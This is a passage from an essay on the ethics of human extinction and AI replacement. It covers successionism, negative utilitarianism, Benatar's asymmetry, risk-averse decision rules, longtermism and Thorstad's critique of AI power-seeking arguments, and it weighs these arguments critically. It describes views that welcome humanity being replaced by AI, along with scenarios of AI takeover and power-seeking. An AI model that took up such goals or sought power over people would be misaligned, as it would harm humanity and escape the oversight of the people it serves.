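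Samuel calls these views highly influential and no longer fringe. Her report shows that some people in the AI industry hold them, but guests at a symposium on replacing humanity are a poor sample of the industry. When a former congressman there argued for AI as a tool, Faggella himself told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Samuel answers the successionists that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. That is true, but conscious machines would presumably be valuable to themselves too.

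Musk's position has become less clear since his argument with Page. According to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped in 2014 that we were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no further role. By February 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (thezvi, 2026) that Musk would be content if no humans survived, provided the AIs were conscious and intelligent. On 5 October, Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

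*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects reactions to the post. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Ball read it much the same way. The post doesn't specify what happens to the humans, who could in principle live on afterwards. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that Musk still voices concern about AI safety. According to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026), he said on 1 December that he wanted a future in which both humanity and AI develop.

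Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the word "successionism" covers only those who want separate, autonomous machines to displace us. Many others in Silicon Valley reject that goal but hope to become digital beings themselves. Torres expects *Homo sapiens* to die out in their future too, since the new beings would find us useless and in the way. The word does leave out this second route to extinction. But Torres is only predicting that the new beings would not keep us, which does not show that everyone who hopes for them wants humans gone. The two routes also differ greatly for people alive now, because someone who chooses to upload her mind has not been murdered.

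Jan Kulveit offers a psychological explanation of successionism in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. People who build AI while believing that it might destroy humanity are under great mental strain and will be drawn to stories in which their work is heroic and the future turns out well. This may explain why the idea spreads, but it doesn't show that the idea is false.

Most public arguments about AI risk do not seem to be about whether extinction would be acceptable. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. But the guests often left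 their value judgements unstated, so the researchers had to infer many of them.

Surveys offer only indirect evidence of what the public thinks about replacement. When the Sentience Institute, an American research group, surveyed adults in the United States in 2023, about 69% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. This suggests that most don't want such machines built, but it doesn't show how they would compare C with D. Coleman and colleagues' question about human extinction did not mention machines taking our place. Torres asserts, without citing a survey, that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by digital beings. To find out whether the machines' consciousness matters to people, researchers would have to describe the successors as conscious to some participants and as unconscious to others. They would also have to separately vary whether humanity dies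 out peacefully or the machines kill everyone, since participants who reject replacement may object only to the killing.

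## Could a future in which we survive be worse than one in which we do not?

In outcome A, humans and the rest of life survive, but survival doesn't guarantee that their lives will be good. People could live for centuries under a tyrant, or run an economy on the labour of machines that suffer. Some philosophers think extinction would be better than such a future, and a few think it would be better than almost any future. They base these views partly on theories about how much suffering matters and partly on guesses about how much there will be.

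### If only suffering counts

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed aiming for "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. As a way of ranking outcomes, this becomes negative utilitarianism, which holds that one outcome is worse than another if it contains more total suffering, however much happiness it also contains. On this view, a world of a billion very happy people, one of whom has a headache, is worse than an empty world.

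R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, imagined a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying a natural death, even if only from a toothache. Using the weapon would prevent all that suffering and cause none, so negative utilitarians apparently have to hope that the ruler uses it. Smart took this as an objection to the theory.

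Mogensen objects that killing all humans would leave other animals to go on suffering, so Smart should have said that the theory favours the end of every being that can suffer. A negative utilitarian would therefore rank outcome C, where nothing feels anything, above A. But B could be worse than A if humans would have reduced the suffering of wild animals, and D could be the worst of all if the machines suffer. A negative utilitarian would therefore need to know which outcome a runaway AI would bring about before welcoming it.

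People who use Smart's argument often hold another form of utilitarianism, and Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that these theories have a similar problem. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the ruler should kill everyone if he could replace them with sufficiently happy beings, just as the total view favours replacing humanity with slightly happier machines. Knutsson thinks the two objections are about equally strong, so a traditional utilitarian can't rely on one and dismiss the other.

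This is a fair reply to a strict utilitarian, although her theory recommends killing only if happier beings can replace the dead, while the negative theory recommends it whenever a suitable weapon is available. Anyone who thinks there are things we may never do to people can reject both conclusions. But the negative theory is hard to accept even if we use it only to rank outcomes, because it ranks the empty world above the one with the headache.

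A milder theory avoids that result. On this theory, happiness can make up for headaches, but some suffering is so terrible that no amount of other people's happiness can make up for it. Since a long future will almost certainly contain at least one person who suffers that much, extinction may still be better. It is also difficult to decide where to draw the line. If ten years of torture fall just beyond it and nine years and 364 days do not, one extra day of torture outweighs the happiness of everyone who will ever live.

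Mogensen says that few philosophers today take negative utilitarianism seriously, though he finds something compelling in Popper's idea that suffering demands a response that the mere absence of pleasure does not. The Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, disputes that the view has so little support. Its *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* lists several academics with views of this kind. Work on the theory also continues. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) bases it on people's needs, hoping to avoid implying a duty to end all sentient life. *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World* (Tabatabaei, 2026) reassesses Smart's argument.

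### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar doesn't deny that happiness is good for people who exist. He argues that it is nevertheless no reason to bring anyone into existence, because absent pain and absent pleasure differ in value:

| | If a person lives | If the person never lives |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | its presence is bad | its absence is good |
| Pleasure | its presence is good | its absence is not bad |

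The right-hand column contains the controversial claims. Benatar thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone misses out. In support, he argues that we are glad nobody is suffering on an uninhabited island, but we don't grieve for the happy islanders who might have lived there.

Never existing then has the advantage of avoiding pain, and missing out on life's pleasures is no disadvantage. Since every life contains some pain, Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a net harm, even for someone whose only misfortune is a pinprick, and that it would be better if no more people were born.

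Mogensen argues that the conclusion doesn't follow even if everything in the table is correct. Suppose Csaba could have either of two lives, each with two equally long halves:

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Mild life | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed life | 5 | –1 |

1. The mild life contains no pain at all. Benatar says that such a life is neither a harm nor a benefit, and that we should be indifferent between it and never existing.
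2. The mixed life is better for Csaba than the mild one, since he gains 4 in the first half and loses only 2 in the second.
3. The mixed life therefore can't be worse for him than never existing, although it contains pain.

Benatar could reject step 2, but he would apparently have to deny that anyone can be better off by accepting some pain to gain greater happiness. On that view, a woman who trains through blisters for a race she will remember with joy all her life is making a mistake. His argument and Holtug's argument from the procreation asymmetry both fail because they assume that something bad and something neutral must add up to something bad.

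The objection doesn't show that people's lives are good. If the second half of Csaba's life were at –20, the mixed life would not be better than the mild one, and step 2 would fail. Benatar argues separately that most lives are much worse than the people living them believe, and if he is right, he doesn't need the asymmetry.

### Thinking extinction better without wanting anyone killed

Benatar accepts extinction when a species dies out because its members stop having children, but not when something kills them. He thinks a life that was not worth starting can still be worth continuing, because a person who already exists has an interest in staying alive. By his standards, a runaway AI that killed everyone would do a terrible thing to eight billion people, even if the empty world afterwards was an improvement.

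Almost all other pro-extinctionists reject killing too. One exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe group that has called for exterminating humanity for the sake of the planet. Negative utilitarians have more trouble than Benatar explaining why killing is wrong, at least when it is painless, because in their theory death takes nothing that matters from its victims. They can add a rule against killing to their ranking of outcomes, as other people do. They can also point out that an attempt to kill everyone would probably fail and leave the survivors in misery.

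### Will the future be good?

Someone who thinks that happiness can make up for suffering still has to ask whether it will. In the final section of the last book he published in his lifetime, in 2011, Parfit asked whether the good in all of history would outweigh the bad. Mogensen recounts that Parfit's answer was brief and inconclusive, but leaned towards yes. Parfit wrote that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good". Mogensen remarks that "might" falls far short of "will". Ord similarly says that his own hopes for humanity are about its potential and not a prophecy.

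People's reports about their own lives give some reason for hope. In an international survey that Mogensen cites, about 84% of respondents called themselves very happy or quite happy. The share who were very happy was 32% overall and 67% in Mexico. Benatar would answer that people overrate their lives because they remember good times more easily than bad ones and get used to their troubles. He may be right to some extent, but it is odd to tell people who are glad to be alive that they are wrong about how good their lives are.

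The philosopher Roger Crisp is more pessimistic. He imagines an asteroid about to hit the Earth and asks whether the impact would be good or bad if only pleasure and pain counted. He thinks many people's immediate answer, that it would be very bad, is hasty, because so many creatures are involved and they fare so differently. The answer depends heavily on how we weigh the worst experiences. Someone who would refuse to endure an hour of the worst possible agony in return for any pleasures, however great, may also doubt that other people's pleasures could make up for such hours.

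Such refusals are weak evidence, though, because people may refuse only out of fear of agony. People who have been through terrible pain are often glad that they lived. Crisp's doubts make it harder to be confident that the future will be good, but they don't show that it will be bad.

### Suffering among digital minds

If most future minds are digital, how they feel could determine whether the future is good. Mogensen notes that digital minds could make the future far better or far worse, because they would be easy to copy and might have feelings unlike those of any animal. For example, duplicating a program that suffers would require only another computer.

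Suppose ten billion people each have a well-being of +50, supported by a trillion digital workers at –1 each. The people's well-being comes to 500 billion and the workers' to –1,000 billion, so the total is –500 billion. On the total view, this world is worse than an empty one, even though every human in it has an excellent life. If the workers were at +1 instead, the total would be 1,500 billion.

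The treatment of farm animals suggests that people might let this happen. Pettigrew (2022) points out in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that average human well-being has risen greatly in the past few centuries, while the well-being of livestock has fallen sharply and their numbers have greatly increased. Digital workers might fare even worse, because their complaints would not prove they were in pain, and their owners would have a financial reason to assume they were not.

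A runaway AI could also create minds that suffer, perhaps by running them as workers or simulating them in experiments. Even if it weren't cruel, an AI with no concern for their feelings would have no reason to stop when they suffered. Under human rule, at least some people might object and press for better treatment, as some do for hens. Humans still might not treat digital minds better than an AI would, since an AI might have no use for minds that feel pain.

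The possibility of digital suffering is therefore a reason to worry about both outcomes A and D. It favours extinction only if we can be confident that extinction would lead to C, in which no machines have feelings.

### Refusing the gamble

A person can expect the future to be good on balance and still be unwilling to risk its being terrible. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, use an example in which a planet has a 70% chance of utopia, worth +100, and a 30% chance of dystopia, worth –100. Extinction counts as 0. The expected value of survival is

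0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (–100) = 40

which is better than 0. Lara Buchak, a philosopher who works on decisions under risk, defends a theory that lets people be more cautious. We start with the worst outcome, –100, because survival will be worth at least that. Then we add the possible improvement, which is 200, but multiply it by less than its full probability. One way to do this is to square the probability:

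–100 + 0.7² × 200 = –100 + 98 = –2

By this rule extinction is slightly better. The result is close, and a 71% chance of utopia would be enough to reverse it.

Pettigrew uses an everyday example to show why someone might want such a rule. Sheila is a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one reserve she is sure to see 49 of them. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none, for an average of 50. Choosing the 49 seems sensible, but a rule based only on averages forbids it.

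Pettigrew applies Buchak's theory to four possible futures for humanity. One unit of value is a year of extremely happy life, and the long futures contain ten billion people at a time for a billion years.

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| Middling | about 99% | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 100 | 10⁴ |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | –10¹⁹ |

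The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so survival has a large positive expected value. But squaring the probability of the happy future reduces its weight from one in 100,000 to one in ten billion. The weight of the miserable future is one minus the square of the probability of avoiding it, or about two in ten million. The miserable future therefore has two thousand times the weight of the happy one, and survival scores far below zero. Pettigrew gets a similar result with a milder rule that raises probabilities to the power of 1.5.

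Pettigrew also considers whether art, science and other achievements could make preventing extinction the better choice, since they add value to the happy future and their absence need not make the miserable one any worse. Under the milder rule, they would do so only if they multiplied the happy future's value by more than two and a half. In a later version of the paper, he presents his argument as a challenge to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and says that he is not arguing for hastening extinction.

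### Whose caution should count?

People who don't mind risk might reply that Buchak's rule doesn't apply to them. Pettigrew answers with the case of eight hikers roped together on a mountain. If the leader goes on, they may reach the summit, but if she falls, she will drag everyone down. She can't consult the others, but she knows three of them would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because when a choice could harm other people, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Future generations will probably include many cautious people, so he thinks we should be cautious on their behalf.

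Kowalczyk and Venkatesh agree that many people will want the leader to turn back, but say a simpler explanation is that we shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she doesn't know how the patient feels about risk in general.

Their second objection concerns people whose existence depends on our choice. Suppose a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties, who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious. Or she can wait until her thirties and have a different child, who is sure to be fairly satisfied and will grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice, because the cautious child would reject the gamble and the risk-loving child would prefer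 it. Mogensen argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that nobody has found a suitable way to combine people's attitudes to risk when a decision also affects who will exist.

These objections don't apply to someone who is cautious on her own account. But even she should hesitate to treat extinction as a risk-free outcome with a value of zero. Mogensen points out that if AI causes extinction, machines with unknown goals will control this part of the universe, and human values are easier to predict than theirs. Setting the value at zero also ignores the harm of killing eight billion people. Pettigrew imagines a charity, the Quiet End Foundation, that ends humanity peacefully and painlessly, but a runaway AI is unlikely to do it that way.

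Mogensen has another objection, which works even if extinction would leave the Earth empty for ever. If life exists elsewhere, the value of the whole universe is uncertain whatever happens here. Take the 70% chance of +100 again, and suppose that the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth –1,000 or +1,000. If humanity dies out, the squared rule gives

–1,000 + 0.5² × 2,000 = –500

If humanity survives, there are four possible totals: –1,100, –900, 900 and 1,100. The chance of doing better than –1,100 is 85%, the chance of getting at least 900 is 50%, and the chance of 1,100 is 35%. The rule gives

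–1,100 + 0.85² × 200 + 0.5² × 1,800 + 0.35² × 200 = –481

Survival is now better, although humanity's prospects have not changed. Mogensen finds the same effect with Pettigrew's four futures when the uncertainty about the rest of the universe is large enough. This weakens the case for extinction, but it also makes the rule look strange, because whether humanity should survive ought not to depend on how uncertain we are about aliens whom our survival will never affect.

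Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe another odd case, in which civilisation on a second planet will turn out exactly as it would have here. If the 70% gamble isn't worth taking on Earth, it isn't worth taking there either. If humanity waited a while before dying out, it would have an even chance of developing the technology to prevent that civilisation from arising. Yet under the squared rule, waiting scores –15.5, which is worse than the –2 for dying out now.

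Finally, a person who fears a miserable future could try to prevent it. If she can make that future less likely by one chance in a million, it is better to make a happy future more likely by the same amount than to make extinction more likely, however cautious she is. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that realistic attempts to hasten extinction could make misery more likely. For example, someone who rushed the development of dangerous AI might leave humanity alive but powerless.

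### If we are unsure which theory is right

Few people are certain of any theory of value, so we might weight the value each theory assigns to an outcome by how likely we think the theory is to be correct. Mogensen shows that this can make survival look worse. Suppose someone is evenly split between the total view and a critical-level theory with the level set at 20. For a life at level 5, the total view gives +5 and the critical-level theory gives −15, so the average is −5. She should then treat a future full of such lives as bad, even though she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is good.

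Concern about inequality could have a similar effect. Some people think inequality is bad in itself and others think it doesn't matter, but Mogensen knows of no plausible theory on which it is good. Someone who is unsure should therefore count it as somewhat bad. If the badness adds up over every pair of unequal people, it grows with the population. One rich and one poor person make one unequal pair, while two of each make four. On measures that work more like an average, a longer future need not be worse in this respect. It is also unclear how to compare the units of one theory with those of another, so we can't learn much from these adjustments about a future that is clearly good or clearly terrible.

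### Surviving with only a small part of what was possible

Even if survival is better than extinction, it may be much less good than people hope. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that we have a better than 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but that the future will then probably be less than 10% as good as the best one we could feasibly achieve. The catastrophes he has in mind include AI takeover as well as extinction, and he treats the futures that follow them as worth roughly nothing.

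Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) puts the model in one line, in which *S* is the probability of survival and *F* is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a fraction of the best feasible one:

expected value of the future = *S* × *F*

If the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future achieves 10% of its potential, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future perfect while leaving the risk of catastrophe unchanged would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Improving the future from 10% to 12.5% of its potential would add as much expected value as removing all the risk, since 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.10.

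| *S* | *F* | Gain from certain survival | Gain from a perfect future | Second gain ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.47 |

The first three rows use MacAskill's numbers. The last two, added here, show that the conclusion reverses whenever *F* is larger than *S*. In the fourth row, the future is likely to be nearly as good as it can be. In the fifth, runaway AI or something else will almost certainly destroy us, so survival has more room for improvement.

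The low value of *F* is the most disputable assumption. MacAskill thinks a society like ours without its worst flaws, which many people would call a utopia, might have only a tiny fraction of the value of the best feasible futures. That is easy to believe if value grows with the number of flourishing beings and the universe has room for vastly more of them. Someone who thinks a lasting, just and happy society on Earth would achieve most of what anyone could want will put *F* much higher. Even if *F* is 10%, the future could be far better than the present, so a low *F* is no reason to welcome extinction.

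The comparison is also between complete solutions, which nobody can provide. Because the model multiplies *S* by *F*, raising either by a hundredth of its current value does the same amount of good. Going from an 80% to an 80.8% chance of survival is worth as much as going from 10% to 10.1% of the best future. In practice, the priority depends on which is easier to achieve, and MacAskill admits that improving the future is probably harder. He considers this the strongest objection to his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

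He gives two further reasons for working on how good the future will be. Nearly everyone already has a selfish motive for avoiding catastrophe, whereas few people work on making a good future better. And a world that only just escapes destruction is more likely to be badly run, so saving it may achieve less than the value of an average future suggests. His proposals include preventing small groups from using AI to seize power and deciding what rights digital beings should have. Both could also reduce the risk of a terrible future, although the series is mainly about improving good ones.

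In February, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defended the series in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, writing that it had changed his mind about the best thing to do. He now works for Forethought. In April, MacAskill (2026) reposted the supplement for a week of discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The model can also represent the pessimists' fear if *F* is negative. At *F* = –0.1 and an 80% chance of survival, the expected value is –0.08, and making survival certain would lower it to –0.10. Improving the future would still raise the expected value, and if *F* rose above zero, survival would again be better than extinction.

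## Should preventing the catastrophe come before every other goal?

If outcome A is much better than outcome C, we have a strong reason to prevent a runaway AI, but prevention need not come before every other goal. A woman may consider blindness far worse than unemployment and still spend more of her week on her job than on protecting her sight. How much effort a danger deserves depends on how bad it is, how likely it is, how far our efforts would reduce it and what else those efforts could achieve. There may also be things we must not do even to prevent the worst outcome.

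### Bostrom's rule

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for putting prevention first. He wrote in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), as quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, that for total utilitarians who don't mind risk, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which anyone who wants to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe.

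The rule applies only to impartial motives, so it doesn't tell a father to skip his daughter's birthday. But it ignores all differences between one OK outcome and another. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, argue that it therefore assumes that possible futures fall into two clusters, one very good and one nearly worthless, with little in between. The version that Forethought published in its newsletter gives a counterexample. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 1, the expected values are

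no world government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

world government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

Bostrom's rule favours the government, although the world is better off without it. But if the risk were 10%, the first figure would fall to 0.90 and the government would be worth having. The rule therefore works best for someone who thinks that catastrophe is likely and that most ways of preventing it have only small side effects.

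### The case for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill defend a more careful claim. It covers only what they consider the most important decisions, such as how a society or a donor spends money and which career a person chooses. In these decisions, they argue, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future begins about a hundred years from now. Their argument has four main steps:

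1. The expected number of future beings is vast.
2. Some things we can do now would predictably change how the far future goes.
3. For the same money, the best of these do far more expected good than anything we can do for the near future.
4. When the stakes are this high, and the best options violate nobody's rights and cost us fairly little, we ought to choose one of them.

For the first step, Greaves and MacAskill use a main estimate of 10²⁴ future beings, a low one of 10¹⁸ and a restricted one of 10¹⁴. The restricted estimate is Newberry's figure for an Earth-bound future without digital minds.

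The second step would fail if the effects of our actions always faded. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the world can enter states that last for a very long time. Extinction is the clearest example, and permanent control by an AI could be another.

For the third step, they use insecticide-treated mosquito nets as the standard of comparison. These save a life from malaria for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. The table compares this with the number of lives that $100 would add or save in expectation if spent on reducing three risks.

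| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future beings | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% or more over the coming century, and they think $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove at least a hundredth of that risk. If both estimates are right, $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000, and at the same rate $100 lowers it by at least one in a trillion.

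On the restricted estimate, AI work does four thousand times as much good as nets, but work on asteroids and pandemics does less good than nets. Without space travel or digital minds, the argument therefore depends on the AI figures, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports them. AI work would still do more good than nets if the figures were a thousand times too high, but people can be wrong by that much about something that has never happened.

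The comparison also concerns only the next $100 spent. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it. They are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects, so even they do not claim that prevention should get all the money.

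### If the danger never ends

David Thorstad, the critic of Bostrom's arithmetic, attacked the first step in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose each century is worth *v* if humanity survives it, and every century carries the same probability *r* of extinction. Let *E* be the expected value of the future. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 – *r*. It then gains *v* and faces a future just like the one it faces now, which is worth *E* again:

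*E* = (1 – *r*)(*v* + *E*)

Solving for *E* gives

*E* = *v*(1 – *r*)/*r*

If we remove this century's risk entirely, humanity is certain to gain *v* and to face that future afterwards, so the value becomes *v* + *E*, or *v*/*r*. The gain is

*v*/*r* – *v*(1 – *r*)/*r* = *v*

Removing the risk for one century adds the value of one century, *v*, to the expected value of the future, whatever the level of risk. With a risk of 20% per century, that value rises from 4*v* to 5*v*, and with a risk of 1%, from 99*v* to 100*v*. The gain is no larger in the more dangerous world because the people saved there remain in danger and will probably not last long.

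Thorstad's result makes strong longtermism much harder to defend, but extinction still matters because even one century of human life is worth a great deal. At a constant risk of 20%, humanity can expect about 40 billion more people, as calculated earlier. Spending $100 on AI safety would then save 0.04 lives, compared with 0.025 for nets, a difference well within the uncertainty of the AI figures. If life gets better each century, with successive centuries worth *v*, 2*v*, 3*v* and so on, the gain from prevention rises to *v*/*r*. That is 5*v* at a risk of 20% and 100*v* at 1%, so prevention is still worth less in the more dangerous world.

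Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, reach a similar conclusion from economics. In their model, a constant yearly risk of extinction makes people impatient, because a future benefit counts only if humanity survives long enough to receive it. At a risk of 1% a year, a benefit fifty years away has about 60% of the weight of the same benefit today, compared with 95% at a risk of 0.1%. People who care about their descendants can make up for their own deaths by having children, but this doesn't protect against human extinction. Growiec and Prettner infer that the greater the threat, the weaker the incentive to invest in avoiding it.

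This argument is convincing for a threat that nobody can remove. A family who learn that their roof may collapse have less reason to save for a new kitchen, but more reason to mend the roof. So it matters a great deal whether the danger from AI is permanent or something humanity could end.

Toby Ord believes that we live in an unusually dangerous period that could end. On his account, humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before gaining the wisdom to avoid doing so, and it could still catch up. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. By Thorstad's own formula, the later centuries are then worth

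*v* × 0.9999/0.0001 = 9,999*v*

Surviving this century is worth that plus *v*, or 10,000*v*. Removing a 20% risk of losing it gains 0.2 × 10,000*v* = 2,000*v*.

The gain from removing this century's 20% risk depends on how long the dangerous period lasts and how safe the world becomes afterwards. The table shows this gain if the risk stays at 20% per century until the period ends.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger ends after this century | Danger lasts ten centuries | Danger lasts fifty centuries |
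|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2,000*v* | 269*v* | 1.04*v* |
| 1% | 20*v* | 3.6*v* | 1.0*v* |
| 20% | *v* | *v* | *v* |

Ord's reply works only if the danger soon falls by a large amount. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but an AI able to destroy humanity on Earth could presumably follow people to Mars. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes another way the danger could fall. A superintelligence under human control might help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. If so, the technology that creates the danger could also end it. But it could also give a few people new means of destruction, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

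Newberry's point about lopsided uncertainty applies here too. If there is a 1% chance that Ord is right about the numbers and a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% for ever, the expected gain from removing this century's risk is about 21*v*, and nearly all of it comes from Ord's scenario.

### Can anyone foresee the distant effects?

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled how later events could cancel the effects of what we do now. If people prevent an AI catastrophe in 2040 but a plague kills everyone in 3000, they have gained humanity 960 years rather than a billion. If such an event has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, the benefit lasts about a thousand years on average, and if the chance is one in a million, about a million years. Tarsney found the case for longtermism robust for people willing to act on tiny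 probabilities of enormous benefits. For others, it may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but far from obvious.

We may also be wrong about whether an action helps. Bostrom lists many ways a pause in AI development could backfire. Developers might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, making later progress sudden and harder to control. A pause that came too early might discredit the people who called for it, and a state strong enough to enforce one might become a tyranny. He grants that calls for a pause could also do good, for example by attracting money for safety research.

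Greaves and MacAskill answer that a society unsure how to help could pay for research into the question, or put money in a fund and spend it once somebody knows. To defeat their argument, a critic must show that neither option would help much. Their reply is strong for the far future in general but weaker for runaway AI, because a fund that pays out in 2100 cannot prevent a catastrophe in 2040.

### Small chances of enormous benefits

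Suppose we can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that we should take such gambles however small the probability, provided the prize is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

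Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a long series of gambles. It could start with a thousand lives saved for certain. Each new gamble multiplies the probability of winning by 0.99 and the prize by ten. Every step looks like an improvement, but after about 2,750 steps the chance of winning is one in a trillion. Anyone who accepts every step, and thinks that "better than" is transitive, has to prefer that last gamble to saving the thousand lives for certain. Those who refuse a step must say that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a tiny drop in probability. Both answers are uncomfortable, and the puzzle affects everyone who makes decisions under risk, not only longtermists.

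Greaves and MacAskill also deny that the probabilities in their argument are too small to act on. People wear helmets and seat belts to avoid a one in a million chance of death, roughly the risk of cycling 35 miles or driving 500. They estimate that spending a billion dollars on AI safety has at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A donor who gives $10,000 towards that billion changes the odds by only about one in ten billion, and they concede that this is harder to compare with everyday precautions.

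But the larger estimates of the future depend on a second small probability. The figure of 10¹⁸ could come from a one in a billion chance that humanity fills the Solar System. Somebody relying on it needs both the money to prevent a catastrophe and humanity to fill the Solar System. The restricted estimate avoids this problem because it requires only that humans go on living on Earth for about a million years.

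### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

In all these calculations, the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe is proportional to its probability. Greaves and MacAskill chose 0.1% as a deliberately low figure, and in a survey they cite, the median AI researcher said 5%. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in the field gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. But the question covered every cause, and people who devote their careers to a danger are likely to rate it highly. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions a leading argument for expecting disaster, which is that AIs will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other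 people and the law. He argues that predicting a catastrophe requires showing that many AIs would want power enough to disempower humanity for it, and that neither the known failures of AI training nor mathematical theorems about power-seeking show this. He also reports that GPT-4o, an older language model, refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence of how a far more powerful system would act, and the danger could be large even if this argument for it fails. But he is right that the less likely an AI catastrophe is, the stronger the case for spending the money on poverty or disease.

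### From what is best to what we owe

The last step of Greaves and MacAskill's argument derives a duty from a claim about value. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls their principle extremely modest, and for most donors it is. For example, a woman who has already decided to give away $1,000 violates nobody's rights by choosing AI safety over a museum.

But a government that jailed programmers without trial to prevent a runaway AI would violate their rights, so the principle would no longer apply. Greaves and MacAskill deny that their view would justify atrocities. They argue that some acts may be always or nearly always wrong, however much good they would do, and that there is almost always a decent way to achieve about as much. They suggest, for example, that France could have become a liberal democracy without the guillotine. Their answer depends on a decent alternative being available.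 One usually is, but nobody can guarantee it in an emergency.

Other critics accept that the far future matters most to the ranking but deny that this creates a duty. They may hold that tiny benefits to each of a huge number of people cannot outweigh a large benefit to one. A child who would die of malaria without a net stands to lose nearly her whole life, while $100 of AI research improves each future person's prospects very slightly. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War may well have been obliged to go, even though his fighting would make only a tiny difference to any particular person. They admit that the soldier, unlike someone who donates to AI research, is not giving up a chance to save many identified people.

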